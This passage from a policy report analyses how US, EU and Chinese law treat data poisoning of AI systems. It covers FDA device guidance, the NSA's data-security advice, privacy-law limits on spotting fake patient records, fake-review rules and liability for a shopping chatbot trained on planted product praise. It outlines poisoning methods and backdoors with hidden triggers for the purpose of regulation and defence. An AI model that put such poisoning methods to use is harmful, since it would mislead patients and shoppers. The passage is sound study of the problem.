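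The FDA has finished *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance on security design, labeling and the documents a maker should submit before sale. The guidance replaces a June 2025 version and isn't binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The quality rule behind it, Part 820, is binding. Part 820 now incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485, whose sections on software validation and risk management may oblige developers to set up security processes (DLA Piper, 2026).

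Section 524B also applies to makers of connected devices, but the list of software components it requires helps little against poisoning. The list would include the program that trained the model but not the articles the model learned from.

Guidance can still have practical force, because the FDA decides whether a device may go on sale. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions were about products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The firm gives its impression rather than a count, but the report suggests that reviewers raise these issues before the guidance is final.

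US device regulation has two gaps. The law excludes some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and the hospital's assistant might qualify. A maker can also get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes within the plan generally don't need a new application if the device stays safe and effective. These plans include performance requirements, but a model retrained on narrowly poisoned data could still meet them.

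### Guidance from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, its American partners and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It treats poisoned data as one of three main risks, alongside weaknesses in the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data. It covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues described.

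The advice is more concrete than anything in Article 15. Developers should record where data came from, check its hashes when they download it, and use digital signatures to show who approved each revision. Buyers of datasets or finished models should consider requiring the supplier to certify that it knows of no compromised data in them.

Signatures and hashes do little against false articles that were already in the first version. A supplier that never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign the certificate.

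### Does privacy law hide the attackers?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the main US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) create blind spots that an attacker can exploit. Their best example is the group of fake patients with scripted histories. The law restricts the comparisons that would expose the group, and the hospital may need evidence to justify a comparison that only the comparison itself could provide.

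The legal texts support this for some checks and not for others:

| Check | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model about invented patients | No restriction | No restriction |
| Review who entered or changed records in one hospital | Requires audit controls | Allows it, and requires appropriate security |
| Compare notes across one hospital's patients | Allows it for quality and safety work without patients' consent | Allows it with a suitable legal basis, which need not be consent |
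| Match named patients across unrelated hospitals | Restricts it, with some workarounds | Restricts it, and each hospital needs a legal basis |

HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for "health care operations," which include quality assessment, patient safety and fraud detection. The hospital needs an ethics board's approval for research, but not for these routine checks. HIPAA's security rule also requires the hospital to protect electronic records from improper alteration.

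Sharing records between hospitals is harder, because one hospital can generally disclose a patient's record for another's quality checks only if both have treated that patient. Hospitals can remove identifying details first, but the standard method strips out names and exact dates, which an investigator would need to spot coordinated bookings. Better options are to share a "limited" dataset that keeps the dates, under an agreement on its use, or to hire a common contractor to combine the hospitals' records for quality analysis.

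The GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers the management of health services, and another covers high standards of safety in health care, where EU or national law provides for it. A separate rule concerns decisions about a person that software makes alone. Abtahi and colleagues interpret this rule too broadly when they say that automated pattern analysis with significant effects requires explicit consent. The rule probably doesn't apply if software flags a batch of similar notes and an analyst then decides whether to leave them out of the training data. It would matter if the software automatically refused appointments to patients it had flagged as suspicious.

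Since July 2026, the European Union has allowed a wider range of AI developers and users to process health data to find and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough. The provision doesn't mention poisoning, but a search for bias under it could find an attack that makes an X-ray system miss pneumonia in one group of patients. A hospital can't pass the data to other parties, so the provision doesn't help with comparisons between hospitals.

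Abtahi and colleagues describe the obstacles as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers," which is a better summary than the "paradox" they describe elsewhere in the paper. Hospitals may still avoid lawful checks for fear of breaking the rules, as the paper reports, and this helps attackers as much as a real legal barrier would. Regulators could remove some of that fear without any change in the law by stating clearly that poisoning checks count as safety work.

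The European Health Data Space will connect health data across 27 countries, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt measures for running it. Abtahi and colleagues want those measures to include adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

### Rules on covert promotion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. It bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The Amazon sellers who gave refunds for five-star reviews would break this rule.

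The rule covers star ratings as well as text, so it applies to some of the fake profiles that mislead recommenders. But fake accounts that only click and buy don't involve reviews, and neither do example answers in a training dataset that praise brush B. In these cases, the FTC would have to rely on its general power against deceptive practices, which is broader but leaves more open to dispute.

EU consumer law also bans fake reviews, and it forbids traders to hide the commercial purpose of what they publish. A seller who plants praise for its own brush in training data probably breaks the rule against hiding a commercial purpose. The Digital Services Act's rules on labeling advertisements fit this case less well, because the Act defines an advertisement on a platform as something the platform presents in return for payment. A seller who poisons the shop's data pays the shop nothing, so the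 shop has no advertisement to label.

The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because Article 15 covers only high-risk systems and a shopping assistant isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The closest duty applies to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, which must assess how fake accounts and other manipulation of their service contribute to certain serious risks. Under the 2026 regulation, supervision of AI systems built into such platforms starts with these assessments.

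Chinese law already covered much of what the firms in the March 2026 broadcast were selling. The Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans misleading promotion and organising fake reviews for someone else. Rules from 2023 require a label on product reviews and "experience sharing" that promote a product and include a way to buy it. An article written only for chatbots to read may have no purchase link, so the labelling rule might not cover it.

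China also regulates the training data directly. Its 2023 measures require companies that offer generative AI to the public to use lawful sources and take effective steps to make training data more accurate and objective. Unlike Article 15, the measures cover an ordinary shopping chatbot, but "effective steps" can be interpreted in many ways.

### Who is liable if the developer didn't know?

Suppose the maker of brush B hides promotional answers in a public dataset, and the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on them without noticing. The brush maker is the easiest party to hold responsible because it deceived people on purpose, but its role would be hard to prove. A marketing agency could have planted the answers without telling the brush maker, and the brand's gain isn't evidence of who uploaded the file.

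The shop's ignorance protects it only partly. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is deceptive, so it could order the shop to stop. But to fine the shop under the review rule, it would have to show that the shop knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances imply it knew. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2015 that a company can break the law by misleading a consumer unintentionally. That case concerned false information, though, and "brush B cleans well" may be true. The shop would be at greater legal risk if it had advertised its chatbot as independent. It could no longer claim ignorance once someone had warned it about the bias.

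Under Chinese law, companies that handle or publish a false advertisement generally share liability for consumers' losses if they knew or should have known it was false. For products that affect life and health, they share liability even if they didn't know. It is much less clear whether a chatbot's developer counts as a publisher of advertising.

The shop could try to recover its losses from whoever supplied the dataset. Whether it succeeds depends on the contract, and free datasets usually come with no warranty.

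If a promoted product injures someone, product liability law may apply as well. A new EU directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the software was defective, an attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes. In most member states, the developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to prove for a wrong dose that a pharmacist could have found by questioning the system, but easier for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't compensate a shopper who only bought a worse product.

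In the United States, such a claim would mostly depend on state law and often on whether the developer took reasonable care. The May 2025 guidance is not binding, but it could matter because a developer that kept no record of its data sources would have to explain why it ignored freely available advice from several governments.
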